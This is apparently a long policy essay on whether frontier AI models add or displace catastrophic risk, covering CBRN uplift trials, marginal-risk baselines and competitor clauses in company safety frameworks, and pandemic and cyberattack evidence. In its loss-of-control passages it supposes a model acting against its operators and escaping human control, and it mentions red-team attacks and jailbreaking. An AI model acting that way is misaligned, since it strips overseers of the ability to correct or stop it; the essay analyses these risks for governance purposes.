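If the Utah system turned out to be safer than any dermatologist, that would show only how it behaves when it receives pictures of acne and chooses from a short list. Waymo's crash record covers nearly everything its software does, because the software only drives. But if an acne app runs on a general-purpose model, its prescriptions are a tiny and unusually low-risk sample of what that model does. Someone who wants help building a weapon won't use the acne app, so ten million good prescriptions would be almost no evidence about the model's catastrophic risk from misuse.

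The same gap has appeared on a small scale in Utah, where an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions in an earlier pilot. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board objected to the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is the state's reply. The department's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents. It also mentions a report by an outside "red team", testers who attack a system on purpose, that identified potential vulnerabilities to such attacks. These findings don't conflict, because ordinary patients aren't trying to break the system.

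The stakes are much higher with frontier models. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Nobody could have predicted those requests from Claude's skill at summarising patient notes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that anyone managing these risks has to look beyond a system's intended uses, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

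A safe task record is no better as evidence about loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. The acne system can't do much damage of this kind because it can only pick a treatment from a list. The list keeps the system safe whether or not the underlying model is trustworthy. The same model would lose that protection if it had a computer, an internet connection and a week to work.

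### Search engines, textbooks and experts

People who think the danger of misuse is overstated often point out that the information is already in libraries and on the internet. On this view, the model replaces older sources of dangerous help. Researchers test this idea by measuring "uplift", the extra success a user gains from a model compared with those sources. A 2026 study by Amazon and outside experts, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al.), defines uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with using public tools alone.

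Measuring what a model adds requires a comparison group without it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which students without scientific training used chatbots to help plan a biological attack. The experimenters concluded that models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but they had no comparison group of students using only the internet. Later trials by RAND, with 45 people, and OpenAI, with 100, included that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Both trials covered information and planning, which are only an early part of what an attacker has to do.

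In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) moved the test into a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to also use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and in using AI.

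Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial couldn't detect a moderate effect in either direction, though those with AI did tend to get further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with either no benefit or a large one.

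These results are already out of date. One of the trial's investigators, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), called them a snapshot of mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so poor manual skill wasn't the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift. Gupta and colleagues had written attack plans graded by specialists who didn't know which planners had used a model. They confirmed a material increase for only one of the four kinds of weapon, the radiological.

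(Companies sometimes measure against a rival's model instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial of this kind, which bears on whether one more dangerous model adds anything when others are already available.)

Uplift looks like a substitution calculation because it subtracts an old risk from a new one. Suppose n people attempt an attack, each success does harm H, and the chance of success is p₀ with the internet alone and p₁ with a model as well. Then:

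harm added by the model = n × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack and 1% would succeed with the internet alone. That makes 10 successful attacks. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, there are 14. Even a model that doesn't make success more likely leaves the number at 10. A robotaxi that never crashed, by contrast, would remove every crash the human driver would have had on the trips it replaced.

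This difference exists because the attacker keeps the old sources. Someone with a chatbot can still open a textbook, and will use whichever works better. So a low uplift score is good evidence that a model adds little danger and can be a reason to release it, but it can't offset some other danger that the model adds.

p₁ could fall below p₀ in two ways. A model might give such bad advice that it misleads attackers, though that is hard to rely on as models improve. Or the company might watch for dangerous use, as Anthropic did. Librarians don't usually notice when a reader borrows an alarming combination of books. If would-be attackers moved from libraries to closely monitored models, companies could catch some of them, and the world might be safer than it was before chatbots. But this only works while attackers use a monitored model, and someone who is blocked but not caught can go back to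 the library. Because the reduction in risk comes from catching people, it is better to count it as a form of protection.

### Human control of dangerous systems

Some human activities carry catastrophic risk, and a model could in principle take them over. In the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, which turned a mechanical fault into a partial meltdown. A machine that read the instruments correctly would have done better. But when the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged it to be a false alarm, and a machine in his place could have done much worse by trusting the warning.

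Replacing the operator of a dangerous system is the possible answer closest to a robotaxi. The old activity is identifiable and has a real harm rate, and a model that takes over a control room displaces the operator completely. But the dangerous system is still there. If half of a reactor's accident risk comes from operator error, even a perfect operator can remove only that half, because the rest comes from other causes, such as failing pumps and earthquakes. A model that commanded nuclear forces flawlessly would still leave in place the missiles and the political leaders who might decide to use them.

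The harm rate is also almost impossible to measure. Suppose human command of nuclear weapons would lead to a nuclear war once a century on average. By the same calculation as for fatal crashes, a replacement would have to run for about 300 years without a war before we could be 95% confident that it was safer. Simulations could test it sooner. They would be quite informative for a power station, because engineers know a lot about how power stations fail, but less useful for war, where the most important situations are those nobody thought to simulate.

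The same model in fifty control rooms could also fail in all of them on the same day, like a fleet of robotaxis after a bad update. Having a person make the final decision helps only if that person notices bad advice. The clinicians in the African study acted on more than half of the harmful recommendations they received, and they were under less time pressure than someone with ten minutes to decide whether missiles are on their way.

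Models may one day run some dangerous systems more safely than people do. A power grid seems a more promising place to start than a missile force, because small grid failures are common enough to learn from. But no safety record like Waymo's exists for these jobs. Even if one did, it would justify only putting a tested system in a particular control room, and an electricity company can use a model without the public having access to it.

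### Perhaps it replaces nothing

When an AI company releases a new model, no laboratory that handles dangerous viruses closes, no country dismantles a missile, and no terrorist group disbands. The existing catastrophic hazards all continue. Some get worse if the model helps people exploit them, and the model also brings new hazards, such as loss of control, that had no human-run version to replace. Ziosi and colleagues likewise write that frontier AI both amplifies existing risks and brings new kinds of challenges. In the formula, D is therefore zero, and all the catastrophic risk the model adds is new.

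The best reply is that a general-purpose technology replaces too many things to list. Electric light electrocuted people, but it also replaced gas and oil lamps that burned down houses and poisoned the people inside. Someone who judged it in 1880 by counting electrocutions would have missed most of what mattered. Frontier models might similarly replace thousands of human activities that each do a little harm, such as writing insecure software or misreading scans. If nobody has added up those harms, r_old is unknown, and treating it as zero is a mistake.

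That is a good objection to anyone who says models remove no harm. It is a much weaker response to concerns about catastrophic risk, because nearly all the activities on such a list cause ordinary harm, one patient or one company at a time. Whether reducing ordinary harm should offset the chance of a catastrophe is a separate question. To show that a model replaces catastrophic risk, its defenders would need to find old activities that could themselves cause a catastrophe and show that people do less of them.

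Dangerous laboratory work is one plausible example. If a model could reliably predict how a mutation would change a virus, some scientists might not need to create the mutant. But D could easily be small here. Good predictions make research cheaper and suggest new things to try, so scientists might run more dangerous experiments rather than fewer, just as drivers with efficient cars drove further. Nobody has added up the harms that models cause across all their uses either, so the lack of data doesn't support one side over the other.

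For catastrophic risk, then, frontier models currently replace almost nothing. That could change if they took over enough dangerous work and did it well, but a company can't claim credit for that before it happens.

### Replacing a hazard and protecting against one

Many people who expect AI to make the world safer hope it will help scientists develop vaccines faster, or help programmers fix software before criminals attack it. They are thinking of protective effects, in which AI reduces some other risk, rather than of replacement. Viruses and criminals would still exist, but they would do less damage.

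The acne app could replace a doctor for patients who would otherwise have seen one, and the gain would be any mistakes it avoids that the doctor would have made. For patients who would otherwise have gone untreated, it would replace nobody and protect them against a disease.

With replacement, the saving comes automatically with use, as it does when a passenger takes a robotaxi instead of driving, but protection usually depends on other people. A model might help design a vaccine in a week, but someone still has to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, and the model's risks may arrive before any of that is finished. Protection also has no displacement rate to measure, so one has to estimate how likely a pandemic would be with and without the model, which takes a different kind of evidence.

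One advantage of protection is that it may not require taking the whole risk. A robotaxi can prevent a human driver's crashes only by going on the road, but a company could let vaccine researchers use a model for years before releasing it to anyone else.

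## If rivals' models already pose the same danger, does one more add any?

AI companies already use a substitution argument in which a new model replaces a rival's model rather than something people do. Suppose one company sells a model that could help a terrorist build a weapon, and another company then releases an equally dangerous one. If everyone who uses the second model would otherwise have used the first, the second release leaves the world no worse off.

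If a new model is only as safe as its rival, r_new and r_old in the formula for net risk are the same number, r, so the net change in harm is M × r × (1 − D). That is zero only if D is 1, meaning that every hour people spend with the new model replaces an hour with the old one. Waymo can avoid adding harm even at a fairly low displacement rate because its cars are much safer than human drivers.

### Two baselines

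Marginal risk is the extra risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. A 2025 paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separates two baselines that companies tend to confuse. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one limited to the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time with the internet alone and 5% of the time with the best model on the market. A new model that also gives attackers a 5% success rate adds four percentage points of risk against the pre-AI baseline and none against the post-AI baseline. Most of the uplift trials described earlier used a pre-AI baseline, while Reflection's trial against a rival's model used a post-AI one.

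*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to estimate a pre-AI baseline. Researchers use historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate how likely each step of an attack would be without language models, then estimate how much the models change each step. This method is harder to apply to loss of control, which has no pre-AI version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for a post-AI baseline, under which an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere. It also warns that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically.

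A post-AI baseline is the right one for predicting what a single release will change if other developers carry on as before, but it can't measure the total danger AI has created.

### What the companies' policies allow

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they will handle catastrophic risks. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed these frameworks for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

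Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with tools that are already available, which could include a rival's model. Google DeepMind may relax its security if other public models are about as capable and less secure, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework a lower score for allowing this kind of reasoning. Meta treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that model. Read literally, this means that if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

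OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, is more explicit. It lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so this clause appears to be in force.

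Anthropic's position has changed more. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. In 2024 it extended this to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had loosened its restrictions on those grounds, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

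In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates measures the company will take regardless of its rivals from stronger ones that it recommends for the entire industry but won't promise to take alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals lagged behind, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

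An appendix to the policy sets out three commitments about competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
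| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with its rivals and one of them is careless. The second doesn't apply if even one rival is careless, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that is a much softer promise.

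If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other companies' models, it must report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs and how that affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument about other companies' models plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

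Anthropic's policy still uses something close to a pre-AI baseline to judge how dangerous a model is. To assess whether a model could replace scarce experts in designing a new biological weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world where the best models available are those of 2023. It may use a post-AI baseline when it decides whether to go ahead despite the danger.

### What a company would have to show

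Williams and colleagues break the competitor argument into three claims, and found that none of the frameworks explained how a company would establish them.

The company has to show that the rival's model really is dangerous enough. This is hard even with one's own model: when Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it still hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated and often use different methods. (It is easier when the rival has published the model's weights, because anyone can then download and test it. Companies have also occasionally evaluated one another's models.)

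The company then has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and testing a model from outside won't reveal all of them. For example, a rival's model may answer a dangerous question, but the rival may review the conversation an hour later and close the account. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, so they probably can't compare them reliably with a rival's.

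Mistakes about either claim can lead a company to loosen its safeguards when it shouldn't, and commercial pressure makes these mistakes more tempting.

Finally, the company has to show that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk, and there is no agreed definition of "meaningfully." The uncertainty also compounds across the three claims. If a company were 80% sure of each one and its errors were independent, it would be only about 51% sure that all three were true.

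### When a second model adds to the first

The argument works best for misuse, because a terrorist needs only one capable model and a second may make no difference. But Williams and colleagues say this holds only if the terrorist knows that the first model can help, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

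People don't always look for the most useful model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that more firms were using several models but that most still concentrated their use on one. Their finding is about businesses, but an attacker might also stick with a familiar model. If its maker loosens the safeguards because a lesser-known competitor's model already poses the same danger, that attacker gains help they might never have found.

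Two models can also be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone. In a two-stage attack, for example, one model might give the attacker a 50% chance of completing the first stage and a 10% chance of completing the second, while another model does the reverse. Either model alone gives a 5% chance of success, but an attacker who uses each for the stage it is better at has a 25% chance. Releasing the second model therefore makes the attack five times as likely to succeed, even though that model is no more dangerous by itself than the first.

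Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of a user's delusions, grows with the number of people exposed. Say an unsafe model has 50 million users, and an equally unsafe one attracts 30 million, 12 million of whom switched from the first. The displacement rate D is 0.4, and 68 million people now use an unsafe model, 36% more than before. Some releases mostly attract new users and others mostly take users from competitors, so a company would need evidence about its own release before assuming that D was close to 1.

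The argument that one more model adds little danger is weakest for loss of control, because each new model is another chance for something to go wrong. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same risk raises the chance that at least one escapes to nearly 2%, unless both would fail for the same reason.

The machine learning researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. He estimated that with perhaps three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk would be between a third and a tenth of the total. If the total is a risk of human extinction, even a tenth of it is unacceptable.

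A reply to Krueger shows that the marginal risk can be much smaller than that. In its example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making such an AI safe. The first one built decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent later dangerous ones. With three developers, the chance that at least one builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Nine tenths of those cases end in disaster, so the total risk is 89.28%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points.

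The table compares this with a case where each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

| Number of developers | Total risk in the reply's example | Added by the last developer | Total risk at 1% each | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 1% | 1 point |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 2.97% | 0.98 points |

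The third developer adds only 2.88 points in the reply's example because disaster is already very likely. When the risk is low, the third developer adds almost as much as the first.

Each of the three developers could also correctly say that, given the other two, it adds only 2.88 points. Those contributions total 8.64 of the 89.28 points, so no developer counts the remaining 80 or so as its own, even though the whole risk would vanish if all three stopped. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem with asbestos. A worker spends time at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some countries would hold all the operators liable.

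The reply's figures assume that the developers succeed or fail independently. If the same technical obstacle stopped either all of them or none, the total would be 72% for any number of developers, and the second and third would add nothing. The calculation also assumes that an extra competitor doesn't make the others hurry. If a third developer's arrival cut the chance of a safe AI from 10% to 7%, the total would rise to about 92.3%. The third developer would then add 5.9 points, about twice as much as in the reply's calculation. Economists have modelled this kind of pressure, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier work on how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

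### How small increases add up

A post-AI baseline rises every time a company releases a more dangerous model. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI, and a company may release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the current risk. If ten companies each release four models a year, and each model adds the full 0.1 points, the risk after a year is 5%, even though every release complied with the rule. With a pre-AI baseline, the second release would have exceeded the same limit.

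A company could also get around the rule on purpose by dividing one large improvement into ten small releases. It could reach the same level of danger just as quickly without any release exceeding the limit.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the six companies above, acknowledged this problem in June 2025 and called it "risk creep". The problem is worse if the limit is a percentage of the current risk, since the permitted increase then grows each time. If each release could raise the risk by 10%, the risk could grow about tenfold after 24 releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

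A fixed baseline would stop the creep, but the Frontier Model Forum worries that it would handicap careful developers while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. Such a baseline also doesn't account for changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI, and it doesn't limit the total risk if companies apply it to one model at a time. Ten models that each add 0.1 points to the risk that would exist without AI would all pass, though together they could add a full point. Someone therefore has to track the total, and a regulator with access to every company's tests could do that much better than any one company.

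### What one company's restraint can achieve

There is a serious case for judging a model by the danger it adds to what rivals' models already pose. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

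Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gives the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, so they would not follow Anthropic in holding back. A pause might not alarm governments either. Anthropic strengthened its biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused while the evidence was this unclear might seem to be raising a false alarm.

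Karnofsky also says that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very costly pause, so the company was under enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They came to prefer the new policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left the commitment and its escape clause in the policy, they argue, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't.

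This is a good argument for a careful company to stay in the market, but a much weaker one for lowering its safeguards. Suppose the careful company's model causes 1 unit of harm per thousand users and a rival's causes 3. If the careful company withdraws and its 100,000 users all move to the rival, the harm they cause or suffer rises from 100 units to 300, so staying prevents 200 units. If the company stays but loosens its safeguards until its model causes 2.9 units per thousand users, it still meets OpenAI's condition of being more protective than the rival, but it prevents only 10 units.

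The rival's behaviour can also change. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Some of those risks may be avoidable, because the other companies are watching Anthropic and making the same calculation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to.

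Companies in other industries can rarely use a careless competitor as their baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as good as the existing state of the art. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for assessing AI systems, similarly compares a new system with the process it would replace. The nearest precedent for a competitor clause is in biology, where people sometimes argue that one more laboratory working with a virus adds little risk if several already do. Those laboratories, however, operate under strict regulation.

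A careful AI company that takes users from a careless one is roughly like Waymo replacing human drivers, because it prevents some of the harm those users would otherwise have caused or suffered. A company that loosens its safeguards to match a rival is more like a robotaxi firm that removes sensors from its cars because another fleet drives without them. The other fleet's cars would still crash, and the firm's own cars would crash more often.

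## Does AI make pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear war less likely?

A new model may add little danger if a rival's dangerous model already exists, but that doesn't make the world safer. Anyone who argues that AI lowers catastrophic risk overall has to name a catastrophe that it makes less likely or less deadly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 and help prevent nearly all natural infectious disease.

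*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs a broader argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun from an interview. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, so attack and defence take turns getting ahead. For example, if someone uses an AI to manipulate you, your AI assistant will filter out the messages. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, replies that this works in cybersecurity, where people can recover from their mistakes, but an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.

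Koçak and colleagues find that the two agree about what AI can do now, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Whether people could recover depends on the hazard, so it makes sense to consider each hazard separately.

### Pandemics: the danger

AI could protect people from pandemics by spotting outbreaks sooner, speeding up vaccine development and finding drugs. It could also help someone start a pandemic by teaching laboratory skills that most would-be attackers lack. Nobody has measured how either effect changes the chance of a pandemic, but forecasters have estimated the risk.

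*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, contains the largest set of forecasts. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how likely this would be if AI reached various levels of skill. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% a year if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

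Most participants thought no model would match top virologists on the test until after 2030. Together with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the institute then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched them in April 2025. So the experts probably gave 0.3% partly because they underestimated the models, and 1.5% is closer to what they would have said if they had known how good the models were.

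The experts may also have read too much into a written test. In the laboratory trial described earlier, the leading models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear benefit. A model can evidently answer hard questions about laboratory work without making its users skilled at it. The experts made their forecasts before these results were available. But models have improved since the trial, so it is a poor guide to the risk in 2028.

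The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk, this time starting from a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% in that scenario, and at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. The scenario with safeguards also included keeping the weights of frontier models private, a condition that is hard to restore once a company has published them.

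This is encouraging, but the 0.4% risk is still slightly above the 0.3% baseline, so the safeguards would remove most of the danger that AI adds without making AI protective. Checking DNA orders would also stop some attackers who had never used a chatbot, but governments could require it whether or not anyone released another model, so it would be odd to credit AI with that benefit.

### Lone attackers

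*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, covers only individuals and very small groups. Righetti estimates how many people have each level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would be stopped, and what share would try in a given year. The last two inputs to the model are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic (about 20%) and the number of deaths that would follow (about 2.5 million).

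Righetti then supposes AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps to plan attacks. Under those assumptions, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% a year to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The chance rises less than the number of capable people because most of the newcomers have less training, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

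Righetti's estimate of the risk with AI is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% a year. The bottom of that range is the same as the central estimate without AI. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates, in which AI raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. If AI could also help discover new viruses, Righetti's estimate would be 50,000 expected deaths a year.

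In both studies, the estimated risk rises by a factor of about five to seven. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run Righetti's survey and the field of experts is small. The estimates also assume different conditions. A model has already passed the virology test in the institute's study, but nobody has shown that AI enables an extra 10% of graduates to make a virus, which is the condition in Righetti's survey.

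### Pandemics: the protection

Neither study estimated how many lives AI might save in a natural pandemic, which is the benefit Amodei mostly hopes for. The Covid pandemic gives some idea, though it came before today's frontier models.

On 31 December 2019, BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports and airline data, warned its clients about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan that turned out to be Covid-19. But ProMED, an email list run by human experts, had posted about the same cases the day before. Most governments then took weeks to respond, so another day or two of warning would probably have achieved little.

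Designing a Covid-19 vaccine took far less time than testing, manufacturing and approving it. Moderna and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health settled on their design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Trials, manufacturing and review took almost all of that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of about 340. AI could help much more by designing vaccines against viruses like HIV, for which nobody has yet designed one that works, or by predicting which candidates will fail so that companies don't waste months testing them.

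The best evidence that AI offers protection comes from a Covid treatment. In February 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing medicines that might treat Covid, and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A large British trial, RECOVERY, later randomly assigned hospital patients to receive it or not. About 12% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who didn't.

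This is a rare case of a properly measured protective effect, but it gives only modest support to the case for frontier models. BenevolentAI's system was a specialised tool, and a company can build such a tool without releasing a general-purpose model to the public. Doctors were already testing similar anti-inflammatory drugs, so they might have tried baricitinib anyway. The drug also saved lives in a pandemic that had already started, but it didn't make the next one less likely.

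Unlike an attacker, a vaccine maker has to wait for trials and manufacturing. If AI speeds up the thinking on both sides equally, the attacker gains more, because thinking is a larger part of what holds the attacker back. Governments could change this by building vaccine factories and planning trials before an outbreak, so that designing a vaccine faster would mean having it sooner.

### Cyberattacks: more flaws found, and more exploited

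Many cyberattacks depend on a flaw in software, such as a mistake that lets a stranger log in without a password. A model that reads code well can find these flaws. The people who maintain the software can use it to fix a flaw before anyone attacks, but criminals can use it to break in if they find the flaw first.

People are finding more security flaws. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the public register gained more than 100,000 flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. VulnCheck, the American security firm that counted them, thinks researchers found most of them with AI's help. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

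If the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed the same while the total doubled, they exploited twice as many flaws. For example, 1.4% of 48,000 flaws, roughly the total for 2025, is about 670, while 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400.

Other counts show a smaller increase. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that it knows attackers have used. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports a finding by Cisco's security arm, Talos, that additions to this list rose by 37% while newly published flaws rose by 105%. A later count, KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), has 324 additions by 27 November, against 224 in 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that a separate list used by Google's threat researchers had 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025.

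Attackers are clearly exploiting more flaws than before, but they never exploit most of the new ones. Microsoft's monthly updates covered about 100 flaws on average before June 2026. The October update covered 1,415, of which attackers had exploited one.

Attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, or 1.3%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). That is about the usual rate, which suggests that AI does not mostly find flaws too obscure for criminals to use.

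None of these figures measures damage. A single flaw in software that every hospital uses could do more harm than a thousand flaws in programs that hardly anyone uses. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been in 2026 without AI.

### Finding a flaw protects only if somebody fixes it in time

Suppose defenders use AI to find 1,000 unnoticed flaws in old software. If they did nothing, attackers would eventually find and use 50 of them (5%). If they publish fixes instead, attackers learn about all 1,000 at once and use 14 (1.4%) against people who haven't yet updated, which is 36 fewer. But if attackers would have found and used only five (0.5%) on their own, publishing the fixes would lead them to use nine more.

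In one respect, AI strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws in old code. Attackers can use a model to search the same code and would find more of the flaws themselves, so leaving them unfixed becomes more dangerous. There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. More than 1,600 of the flaws that Anthropic's models found were duplicates, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) links this to the delay in reporting them, which gives other people, possibly including criminals, time to find them first.

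Once a fix for a software flaw comes out, attackers can still exploit the flaw on machines that haven't installed it. They can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out how to break into machines that still run the old one. Greig reports that Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI for this. In one of the researchers' examples, an AI agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Within four days of the announcement, one group of attackers was using the flaw, and within a week five more were too.

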